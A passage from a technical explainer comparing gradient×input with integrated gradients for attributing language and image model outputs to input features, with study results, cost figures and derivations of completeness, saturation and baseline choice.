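*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient×input to compare 239 open-weight language models. It aims to give each model a short list of numbers, with similar lists for models that depend on their input in similar ways. The researchers chose gradient×input because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample, and because its simple formula let them prove that small changes to a model's weights change its list only by a bounded amount.

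Each model receives 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks. For each answer option, the target score is the log-probability of the whole option given the question, and the aggregation rule is the signed sum. The correct answers are not used. Each option is a separate target, so a question with four options needs four backward passes, and the total is several times higher than one per sample.

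The models split text into different tokens, so their scores don't line up. Wang and colleagues spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then add up the character scores within each word. Each model then has one score for *superb*, in the same position, whether it splits the word into two tokens or keeps it whole. Joining the scores for all words, options and questions gives a list of around 100,000 numbers per model. A random projection replaces this list with 256 random weighted sums of its entries, which roughly preserves the distances between models.

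A classifier trained on the lists judged whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other, with 87% accuracy. The best competing method reached 82%, but each test set had only about 27 pairs, so the difference is one or two pairs. The lists also predicted the models' benchmark scores, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.89.

The extraction took 18.5 hours on eight RTX 4090 GPUs. Another method, which uses only the models' log-likelihoods on a fixed set of texts, took 6.5 hours. That ratio, 2.8, is close to the rule's factor of 3, though the match may be partly luck because the two methods may not have processed the same amount of text. If time grew in proportion to the number of steps, 50-step IG would have taken 925 hours on the same machine, or more than five weeks.

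A large study was practical here because gradient×input takes little compute, but ABLE provides little evidence about whether the method gives good explanations. Scores can identify a model even when they are wrong about what it relies on, as long as they are wrong in a consistent way. Wang and colleagues didn't test IG, and they acknowledge that it might give more accurate scores in exchange for more computation.

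### When there is no gradient to compute

Gradient×input needs the model's weights and software that can run a backward pass. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text, so users can't get gradients from them however much compute they have. Even with open weights, software built only to generate text quickly may not support backward passes.

If the interface returns log-probabilities for the answer, masking still works. Wang and colleagues tried this on eight models from the Llama-2 family, deleting words from 500 questions and recording the change in each option's log-probability. The lists separated related from unrelated models much as the gradient×input lists had. If the interface returns only text, the user must sample many answers to each altered prompt and count how often the answer changes. With 20 answers per prompt, a 500-token text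 takes 10,020 calls. Computing gradient×input on an open model instead takes little compute, but the scores then apply to that model rather than the one behind the interface.

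## How it compares on human agreement, faithfulness and cost

A low-compute method is a good compromise if it beats other low-compute methods and comes close to those that need much more. In 2020 Atanasova and colleagues compared gradient×input with the plain gradient and with several methods that alter the text. They didn't test IG, so we can't use their study to rank it against gradient×input.

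The comparison used three kinds of network, each trained five times from different random starting weights: BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters; a CNN, which processes short windows of words; and an LSTM, which processes text word by word. All three are small by current standards. The datasets were the film reviews and tweets described earlier, plus e-SNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In e-SNLI, annotators marked about 5 of 27 words.

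The table shows the BERT results for two of the datasets. Agreement is average precision (higher is better), and the deletion score is the area under the performance curve (lower is better). Shapley sampling adds words in random orders and averages each word's effect.

| Scores | Agreement, e-SNLI | Agreement, film reviews | Deletion, e-SNLI | Deletion, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, L2 norm | .624 | .193 | 37.05 | 50.22 |
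| Gradient×input, mean | .356 | .118 | 56.98 | 64.47 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | .615 | .188 | 38.01 | 49.05 |
| Occlusion | .537 | .091 | 55.24 | 69.00 |
| Shapley sampling | .511 | .168 | 56.05 | 65.84 |
| LIME | .465 | .127 | 48.14 | 59.04 |
| Random | .297 | .079 | 56.05 | 49.26 |

With the L2 norm, gradient×input agreed with the annotators better than any other method on all three datasets. It also had the best deletion scores on e-SNLI and the tweets. But the plain gradient scored almost as well, so multiplying by the input added little. Across the nine combinations of network and dataset, multiplying raised agreement in five and lowered it in four. For the CNN, agreement fell from .600 to .580 on e-SNLI and from .815 to .774 on the tweets. Multiplying improved the deletion score in six of the nine combinations, but never by more than the standard deviation between training runs.

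On the film reviews, the deletion test gave no evidence that any method was faithful to BERT. Gradient×input scored 50.22, compared with 49.26 for random attribution scores, and the standard deviation between training runs was about 9 points. The test set had only 199 reviews, which average 835 tokens, and BERT can process at most 512. The result is too noisy to show that gradient×input is unfaithful, but it doesn't support using the method on long texts either.

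On the same reviews, gradient×input scores 36.03 for the LSTM, which seems much better than its score for BERT but is hard to interpret. The LSTM classified the reviews much less accurately than BERT to begin with, which lowers the area under its curve whichever words are masked. Atanasova and colleagues report one random score per dataset, not one per network, so there is no random score for the LSTM to compare with 36.03.

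Human agreement can be misleading, as a control with untrained networks shows. On the film reviews, gradient×input with the L2 norm reached an agreement of .110 on the trained LSTM and .107 on an LSTM with random weights, so nearly all of that agreement must come from something other than what the network learned. On BERT, agreement does depend on training. It falls from .193 with trained weights to .079 with random ones, which is the level of random scores.

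Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were the best overall. They averaged five measures: agreement, deletion, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, and how consistent the scores are between similar models and between similar texts. Gradient×input with the L2 norm had the highest average in four of the nine combinations. The methods that alter the text were best at predicting confidence, as expected, since they compute their scores from changes in the output.

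The study also found that, for BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion took about 12 times as much compute as gradient×input, and Shapley sampling about 330 times as much. On the longer film reviews, the ratios rose to about 120 and 4,500. The plain gradient takes the same compute as gradient×input. The occlusion ratios are roughly what you would expect from counting passes through the model. The absolute figures look far too small (about 54,000 operations for a network that multiplies each token by tens of millions of weights), so only the ratios are usable.

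### The effect of aggregation

Changing the aggregation rule from the L2 norm to the mean hurt results far more than leaving out the multiplication by the input. On e-SNLI, it lowered BERT's agreement from .624 to .356 and made the deletion score slightly worse than random. Since the mean and the signed sum rank tokens identically, this result also counts against the signed sum, the only rule that estimates the effect of removing a word.

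BERT's structure may be part of the reason. BERT adds a position embedding and a segment embedding to each word embedding, then normalizes the total by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Let $w$ be the word embedding, $p$ the sum of the other two, and $g$ the gradient just before the normalization. Doubling $w + p$ makes no difference to the normalized result, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target score is therefore flat in that direction:

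$$g \cdot (w + p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad g \cdot w = -\,g \cdot p$$

The word's signed sum is then the negative of the signed sum for its position and segment, so it is a poor measure of what the word contributed. If the program multiplies the gradient by $w + p$ instead, every token scores zero. Using the L2 norm or taking the gradient after the normalization avoids this problem. The identity doesn't hold for Llama models, which carry an unnormalized copy of the embedding forward alongside the normalized one.

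This can't be the whole explanation, because the mean also had much worse deletion scores than the L2 norm for the CNN and the LSTM, which have no such normalization. Atanasova and colleagues also take the gradient at "the embedding layer", which could mean before or after the normalization.

The deletion scores seem to divide by whether a method gives signed or unsigned scores. LIME, occlusion, Shapley sampling and the averaged products give signed scores, while the L2 norm gives unsigned ones. The plain gradient scored almost the same with the mean as with the L2 norm, which suggests that the software took absolute values before averaging, as Captum does by default for that method. If so, every unsigned ranking had a better deletion score than every signed ranking in all nine combinations. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging so many values smooths out the differences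 between tokens, but occlusion gives one number per token without averaging, and it was also close to random on e-SNLI.

I would expect the opposite, because a signed ranking masks the words that support the label first, so performance should fall sooner. I don't know why it didn't. Shapley sampling and random scores also have the same mean and standard deviation on e-SNLI, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Until someone explains the pattern, the study's deletion scores are weak evidence that gradients are more faithful than masking. They are better evidence that users should check that the signed sum works before using it with gradient×input to rank words in a small text classifier.

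### Gradient×input and IG side by side

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests both methods on many models and datasets. *ferret* (2022), which introduced the ferret library, compares them on a single sentence, and *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares them on film reviews. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compares IG with the plain gradient for choosing the tokens used to change a language model's behaviour.

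| Study | Models and data | IG settings | Aggregation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Six small attention models and two transformers, nine datasets | Steps not reported | Signed | IG ahead on 9 of 10 averages |
| *ferret* | XLM-RoBERTa, one sentence | Padding tokens as baseline (library default) | Signed sum (library default) | Mixed |
| Dhaini and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa, film reviews | Not reported | Not reported | Neither leads on agreement or faithfulness |
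| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, three question sets | 5 steps, zero or mask embedding as baseline | Signed sum | 59.75% accuracy with IG, 55.36% with the plain gradient |

Liu and colleagues give the most useful numbers. Four of their small models combine an LSTM or a CNN with one of two kinds of attention, and either classify text or answer questions about it. Two other small models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images. The researchers altered the input by deleting a token, setting the attention it receives to zero, or replacing it with a mask, and averaged the results over all three methods to reduce the influence of any one.

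Their new measure checks whether an explanation gets the sign of its top score right. It replaces the token with the largest absolute score and records a violation if the model's confidence moves in the wrong direction. For example, if *superb* has the largest absolute score in the review signed by Dana, and the score is positive, replacing it should make the model less confident in "positive". If confidence rises instead, the measure records a violation.

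The table gives the averages. "Deletion" is the same measure as in the 2020 study, but on a scale from 0 to 1. "Rank correlation" compares the absolute scores with measured changes in the output. Generic attention attribution multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers.

| Scores | Deletion (lower is better) | Wrong signs (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
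|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small attention models** | | | | | |
| Random | .570 | .425 | .226 | .060 | −.030 |
| Gradient×input | .386 | .121 | .033 | .310 | .437 |
| IG | .345 | .095 | −.004 | .370 | .470 |
| **Transformers** | | | | | |
| Random | .581 | .468 | .189 | .028 | .000 |
| Gradient×input | .560 | .501 | .159 | .090 | .321 |
| IG | .551 | .419 | .139 | .120 | .318 |
| Generic attention attribution | .451 | .212 | .093 | .318 | .434 |

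On the small models, IG beats gradient×input on all five measures, but not by much. Gradient×input achieves 81% of IG's improvement over random scores on comprehensiveness (.250 against .310), 82% on deletion, 84% on sufficiency, 92% on signs and 93% on rank correlation. If IG used 50 steps, gradient×input does so with 2% of the compute. These results are the best evidence here for calling gradient×input a good compromise.

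On the two transformers, IG is still slightly ahead on four of the five measures, but both methods are close to random on deletion and have low comprehensiveness. Gradient×input gets the sign of its top token wrong half the time, slightly more often than random scores do. Generic attention attribution is far better than either method on every measure, so for these models, switching to it matters much more than choosing between gradient×input and IG.

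The normalization identity could explain the wrong signs, since VisualBERT and LXMERT also normalize their embeddings before the first layer. The identity could affect IG too. If the line from an all-zero baseline scales up each token's whole embedding before the normalization, every point on the line is a scaled copy of the input. The signed sum is then zero at every step, so adding steps would not change it. Liu and colleagues offer the number of layers as another explanation. When they added non-linear layers to their small models on two sentiment datasets, almost every method produced more wrong signs.

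Two transformers that answer questions about images provide only limited evidence about text. The averages have no error bars and combine very different results. IG got 4% of signs wrong on one of the image models and 23% on one of the CNNs.

The L2 norm did best in the 2020 study, but it discards the sign, which matters in the sign test. Liu and colleagues didn't test gradient×input with the L2 norm, but they did test raw attention weights, which are also never negative. On the small models, attention weights had the wrong sign in 31% of cases, compared with 12% for gradient×input. The L2 norm may therefore be better only for finding the words that matter.

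### Results without a clear winner

The sentence in *ferret* is only seven tokens long, and an XLM-RoBERTa model classifies its sentiment. The paper lists two versions of IG that are easy to confuse by name. "Integrated Gradient (x Input)" is IG as defined here, while "Integrated Gradient" leaves out the multiplication.

On this sentence, gradient×input has a comprehensiveness of −0.01 and IG 0.00, so removing the top-scored words barely changed the output with either method. Gradient×input does better on sufficiency (0.44 compared with 1.00). IG does much better on rank correlation with the effects of leaving out one word at a time (0.52 compared with −0.81). The −0.81 means gradient×input ranked the words in nearly the reverse of the right order. The paper concludes that its gradient×input scores can't be trusted on any of the faithfulness measures, but this is only one sentence, and averages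 over a dataset could be quite different.

Dhaini and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on a whole dataset of film reviews, also with an XLM-RoBERTa model. They measured faithfulness partly with soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which randomly perturb each token to a degree that depends on its score instead of removing it completely. DeepLIFT was the most faithful method overall. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, agreed best with the annotators. IG led only on complexity, which measures how concentrated the scores are on a few words.

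Concentrated scores are easier to read but may be wrong. A method that put its whole score on *Dana* would be as simple as one that put it on *start*. IG ranked first on neither agreement nor faithfulness in this comparison, despite its extra compute. DeepLIFT needs about twice as much compute as gradient×input because it also processes a reference input, but far less than IG with 50 steps. Rankings from this dataset alone deserve caution, because it consists of film reviews, and in 2020 the deletion test failed to separate gradient×input from random scores on this kind of data.

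### Choosing tokens to steer a model

Nguyen and colleagues judged attribution scores by how useful they were for steering a language model. Their method, GrAInS, adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. To construct the vector, they took 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and used the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities as the target score. They used IG to pick the three tokens that most favoured the preferred answer and the three that most favoured the other. They then replaced each group with a baseline, recorded how the hidden states changed, and extracted the main direction of change across the examples.

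If the scores pick the wrong tokens, the vector should point in a less useful direction and the steered model should answer fewer questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions about truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
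|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG, 5 steps | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

IG beat the plain gradient by 4.4 points on average, with only five steps. The language model was much larger than those in the earlier comparisons, and the task had a practical purpose. SmoothGrad came within 1.6 points of IG and was slightly ahead on FaithEval, so much of IG's advantage seems to come from averaging several gradients, whether or not they are taken along a path from a baseline.

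The plain gradient is a poor substitute for gradient×input here. GrAInS needs signed scores because it treats the tokens that favour each answer separately. The sum of a token's gradient components only estimates the effect of adding the same small amount to every number in its embedding, which is unrelated to removing the token. Gradient×input might therefore have done considerably better, so the 4.4 points can't be read as the gap between gradient×input and IG.

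The gains over the unsteered model are also less certain than the gaps between methods, because that model scores 48.10% on Toxigen in this comparison but 51.19% in the paper's main results. Choosing tokens at random adds 2.7 points on average, so part of the benefit doesn't come from attribution.

Compute time hardly matters for this use. Computing the IG scores, extracting the hidden states and constructing the vectors took 96 seconds for 50 TruthfulQA examples on one RTX A6000 GPU, and each steering goal needs this work only once. Using a single gradient per example instead would save less than 80 seconds, even if IG accounted for all of that time. Even a one-point difference in accuracy would matter far more than the time saved.

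### What the extra gradients buy

Gradient×input looks best mostly in cases where its speed matters least. It came close to IG on small LSTM and CNN models, where 50 integration steps take little time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 16-step IG took ten times as long as gradient×input in Huang and Chan's timings. The GrAInS results on a Llama model of that size suggest that averaging gradients can be worth the extra time, though GrAInS didn't test gradient×input itself.

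Extra compute can also be used to run a different method. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, and reports the time per image. Pixel flipping, the image version of the deletion test, gives lower values for more faithful scores. The values below are for the first 20% of flips.

| Scores | Seconds per image | Pixel flipping |
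|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 1.12 | 7.02 |
| Generic attention attribution | 0.03 | 7.62 |

Averaging 50 gradients with SmoothGrad took 56 times as long as computing one and gave clearly better scores. Generic attention attribution, the method that did so well on Liu and colleagues' transformers, achieved 43% of that improvement and took only an extra hundredth of a second. It achieved 93% of the improvement on selectivity, another deletion measure. SmoothGrad's time is a fair guide to how long 50-step IG would take on the same model, but its scores are a weaker guide to IG's quality because the two methods average the gradient over different points.

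## Where integrated gradients does better, and where it does not

A single gradient shows how the output is changing at the input and nothing about how it got there. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU to show how much this can miss:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ grows from 0, the output equals $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused that rise. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient×input gives $x$ a score of 0. IG averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2, where it is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. It then multiplies the average, 0.5, by the distance, 2, which gives $x$ a score of 1.

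This is the simplest case of saturation. Gradient×input here lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Completeness is a stronger property. It requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output, so if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must get all of the change.

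The proof that IG is complete takes a few lines. Let $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule,

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The result still holds for a ReLU network if the line crosses the network's kinks only at isolated points.

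Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but barely constrains how that sum is divided among the inputs. A method that split the change in the model's output equally among all the words of a review would also be complete, regardless of how much each word affected it.

The same equation shows what saturation looks like with many input features. With a zero baseline, $h'(1)$ is the sum of the gradient×input scores. If the output has levelled off along the line, that sum is near zero, but individual scores can still be large and cancel. A saturated input can therefore produce a vivid map instead of a blank one, with no visible sign of the saturation.

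### Choosing the number of steps

The smooth function $f(x) = \tanh(x)$ levels off at 1 as $x$ grows. From the baseline 0 to the input 3, it rises by 0.995. Its slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so gradient×input gives 0.030. Integrated gradients with one step, at the midpoint 1.5, where the slope is 0.181, gives 0.542. With two steps, at 0.75 and 2.25, it gives 0.960.

Where a program evaluates the gradient matters as much as how many steps it takes. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper uses the gradient at the end of each interval farther from the baseline, so with one step and a zero baseline it is exactly gradient×input.

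| Steps | Gradient at the far end of each interval | Gradient at the midpoint of each interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.965 | 0.995 |

Two midpoints are about as accurate here as 50 endpoints, but real networks are less smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores to within 5% of the true change in the model's output, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

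*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking the sum of the computed scores against $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the practical use of completeness. The difference between the two is the completeness gap. If the gap is more than about 5% of the change in output, the scores can be recomputed with twice as many steps. In the tanh example with midpoints, the gap is 46% with one step and 3.5% with two, so two steps are enough.

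The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output doesn't reveal errors that cancel. For example, if $f = \tanh(x_1) - \tanh(x_2)$ and both inputs are 3, the exact scores are 0.995 and −0.995, and the output is 0 at both ends of the line. Gradient×input gives 0.030 and −0.030, which also add up to 0, so the gap is zero even though both scores are far too small in magnitude. Comparing the scores themselves before and after doubling the number of steps is safer. A percentage gap is also useless when the output has hardly changed.

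One can compute the gap for gradient×input too, with one extra forward pass on the all-zero input. A large gap shows that the gradient at the input isn't representative of the gradients along the rest of the line, so IG will give different scores. A small gap is weaker evidence that the scores agree, because differences of opposite sign can cancel in the total. A large gap is acceptable for some uses. GrAInS, for example, used five IG steps to pick the top three tokens for steering a model, which requires a roughly correct ranking but not an accurate total.

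### Networks where one gradient is enough

Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number $k$ multiplies the output by $k$, so that $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient×input scores, and $f(0) = 0$, so gradient×input is complete for such a function. Each score also equals the corresponding IG score. Differentiating $f(kx) = kf(x)$ with respect to $x_i$ instead shows that the gradient at $kx$ is the same as the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore the same at every integration step on the line from zero, so averaging over the steps doesn't change it.

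A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums) has this property. Multiplying the input by $k$ multiplies every weighted sum by $k$, and ReLU and the usual kinds of pooling pass the factor on. Biases break the proportionality because they stay the same while everything else grows. If the biases grow by the same factor as the input, Euler's theorem holds again, and it shows exactly what gradient×input leaves out:

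$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

where the $b_j$ are all the biases in the network. Gradient×input reports the first sum only. In the example that opened this section, the ReLU is off at $x = 2$, and the constant 1 in front accounts for the whole output.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) used this to design networks in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. They trained three image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns show the average relative difference between gradient×input and IG.

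| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Difference from IG with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. The large differences with biases mean that in an ordinary image classifier a single gradient is far from the average gradient. They don't show which of the two is more faithful, and Hesse and colleagues didn't test gradient×input on the ordinary networks.

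On the AlexNet without biases, they blurred the pixels from least to most important and measured how high the logit stayed. Gradient×input and 128-step IG both scored 7.38, compared with 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for random scores. Multiplying by the input made little difference in the 2020 study of text classifiers, but here it accounted for nearly all of the improvement over random scores, at least on this measure, which depends on the sign of the scores.

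The design helps most in training, where IG requires so much computation. Hesse and colleagues trained small networks on health records to predict whether a patient would still be alive ten years later, and added a penalty that favoured attribution scores concentrated on a few features. They computed the scores either with gradient×input on a bias-free network or with Expected Gradients, a version of IG that draws its baselines from the training data. Expected Gradients needed about 32 gradients per example to match gradient×input, and did slightly better with more. They estimate that using 32 gradients per example would make training a ResNet-50 about 130 times slower.

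The network has to be trained without biases from the start, and it will then always output zero for a zero input, which doesn't suit every task. Removing the biases isn't enough for standard transformers, because the outputs of the attention softmax and the normalization layers don't scale with their inputs.

The result extends to functions where multiplying the input by $k$ multiplies the output by $k^d$. For these, IG equals gradient×input divided by $d$, which is why gradient×input gave twice the true change in the earlier example of $f = x^2$. Gradient×input scores are wrong by the constant factor $d$, so they still rank features in the same order as IG.

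### Average slopes without integration

DeepLIFT deals with saturation without integration steps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that DeepLIFT differs from gradient×input mainly in what the backward pass uses at each nonlinear unit. For a unit with input $z$ and function $\phi$, the choices are as follows.

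| Method | Factor at each nonlinear unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | The slope $\phi'(z)$ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (one rule) | The ratio $\phi(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT | The average slope between the unit's value for the baseline, $\bar z$, and its value for the input: $\dfrac{\phi(z)-\phi(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ |

For a ReLU, $\phi(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Kindermans and colleagues proved the resulting equivalence between gradient×input and relevance propagation. If the network has no biases and $\phi(0) = 0$, a zero baseline makes every $\bar z$ zero, so DeepLIFT's factor is also $\phi(z)/z$. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and IG therefore produce the same scores.

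In the tanh example, DeepLIFT's average slope is 0.995/3, and multiplying it by the input of 3 gives exactly 0.995. With many layers, DeepLIFT only approximates IG, because the chain rule doesn't hold for average slopes. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on most of the networks they tested. The methods diverged on an LSTM, which multiplies activations together, and DeepLIFT also loses completeness there. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which can't happen with gradient×input or IG. Still, if the completeness gap is large and 50 gradients would take too much compute, DeepLIFT is a faster method to try on networks that don't multiply activations together.

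### Removing one input or many

Gradient×input is sometimes closer than IG to the effect of removing a single input. In the earlier example of $f = x_1x_2$, gradient×input gives each input a score of 6, which is the effect of removing that input alone. IG moves all the inputs together, so it divides the credit for their joint effect. It gives each input 3, and the scores sum to 6, the effect of removing both.

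Ancona and colleagues built a test called sensitivity-*n* around this distinction (it differs from the sensitivity property above). A method passes for a given *n* if, for every set of *n* features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. Occlusion passes for *n* = 1 by construction, and IG passes when *n* is the total number of features. No method in their comparison passes for every *n* unless the model is linear on the task, because one number per feature can't describe interactions between features.

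For sizes in between, they drew 100 random sets per input and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes, averaged over 1,000 inputs. Occlusion did best on small sets, while IG and DeepLIFT were better suited to large ones. On a digit classifier built from tanh units, gradient×input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods did. On a very shallow sentiment classifier, all the methods agreed because each word contributed almost independently of the others. On Inception-v3, a much deeper image network, all the gradient methods often got the sign of the effect wrong.

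Gradient×input is reasonable for a small number of inputs considered one at a time, if the slope stays stable between each input's value and zero. Integrated gradients is better suited to measuring the combined effect of a long passage.

IG can even give a score of zero to a feature the output depends on. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would reduce the output to zero. This doesn't violate the sensitivity property, which only covers cases where a single feature differs from the baseline. Gradient×input gives the same scores, because scaling both inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Shapley values would give each input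 one half, and they call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective.

### Choosing a baseline

IG explains the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline the user chooses. For the tanh function at an input of 3, the score is 0.995 with a baseline of 0 and 0.031 with a baseline of 2. Both scores are correct and complete, since each equals the change in output from its baseline. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero.

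Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline that has a target score near zero, so that the IG scores can account for the whole output, and that carries no signal. The second criterion is necessary because one can alter an image of a microscope imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero. As a baseline, that image would meet the first criterion, but the IG scores for "elephant" would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the criteria but can give different maps.

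Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline for text, the zero embedding, isn't a valid input. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance. This is plausible for the models of 2017, but users should check whether it holds for their own model. For their translation model, they zeroed every token except the start and end markers, which keeps the input's structure intact.

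A related problem is that IG averages gradients at points between the baseline and the input, where the network's behaviour may have little to do with how it processes real text. Halfway along the line, every embedding in the review has half its length, and half of the embedding for *superb* is generally not the embedding of any word. Gradient×input takes its one gradient at the real review, so it doesn't depend on how the network responds at these intermediate points. The problem still partly applies, because gradient×input uses that gradient to estimate what would happen if the embeddings were zero.

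Averaging over many baselines, as Expected Gradients does, makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline but multiplies the computation. *IG2* (2024) replaces the usual baseline and straight line with a counterfactual baseline and a path from it to the input, both built using gradients. In its example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs, ordinary IG gives the smaller input a score of zero because that input is never the larger one along the straight line. IG2 gives it a nonzero score. The choice of baseline and path can therefore determine whether an input gets any credit, but the example doesn't show which result is right.

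### Noise from the flat part of the line

IG solves the problem of a flat region at the input by including gradients from elsewhere on the line from the baseline to the input, but it also includes the gradients from the flat region, and there can be many of them. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much these flat-region gradients contribute in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They used 2,500 ImageNet images, three classifiers, a zero baseline and 200 steps. They split the line where the correct class's logit first completed 90% of its rise, then computed IG separately for the rising part and the flat part. The two sets of scores add up to ordinary IG.

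| Network | Where the cut falls (0 = baseline, 1 = input) | Size of flat-part scores relative to rising-part scores | Similarity of full IG to the rising part | Similarity of full IG to the flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Size here means the L2 norm of the scores, and similarity means cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. On Inception-v3, the logit made 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the line. The flat part accounts for a tenth of the change in output, but its scores are two and a half times as large as those from the rising part. On all three networks, the full IG map is more similar to the map from the flat part than to the map from the rising part. This is consistent with completeness because the large positive and negative scores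 from the flat part mostly cancel in the sum.

Miglani and colleagues tested which part was more faithful by deleting pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measuring the area between the two output curves, where a larger area indicates greater faithfulness.

| Network | Rising part only | Full IG | Flat part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
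| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

Discarding the flat part improved integrated gradients by 11 to 17%. It also made the scores more stable when a little noise was added to the image.

Miglani and colleagues didn't test gradient×input, but their results matter for it because it takes its only gradient at the very end of the flat part, which is the less faithful part on all three networks. Saturation is normal for inputs to these classifiers. The flat part alone reached 60 to 63% of full IG's area, though, so gradients from a saturated region carry some information. A single gradient would probably do worse than the average over the flat part, but the study doesn't show by how much.

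The balance also depends on the target score. If the target is a probability instead of a logit, each gradient along the line is multiplied by an extra factor, which is $p(1-p)$ for two classes. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.04 at 96%, so IG gives much less weight to the stretch where the model is already confident. Using a probability doesn't reliably reduce the weight of flat stretches, though, because a flat stretch at a middling probability keeps its full weight.

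Other researchers have changed the path or the weights. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, such as the lowest 10%. The path still runs from the baseline to the input, so the scores stay complete. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the straight line but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the logit along the line at that point, so flat stretches count for almost nothing. The paper compares the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, and the table gives its results for ResNet-101. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first.

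| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 50 steps | 0.498 | 0.181 |
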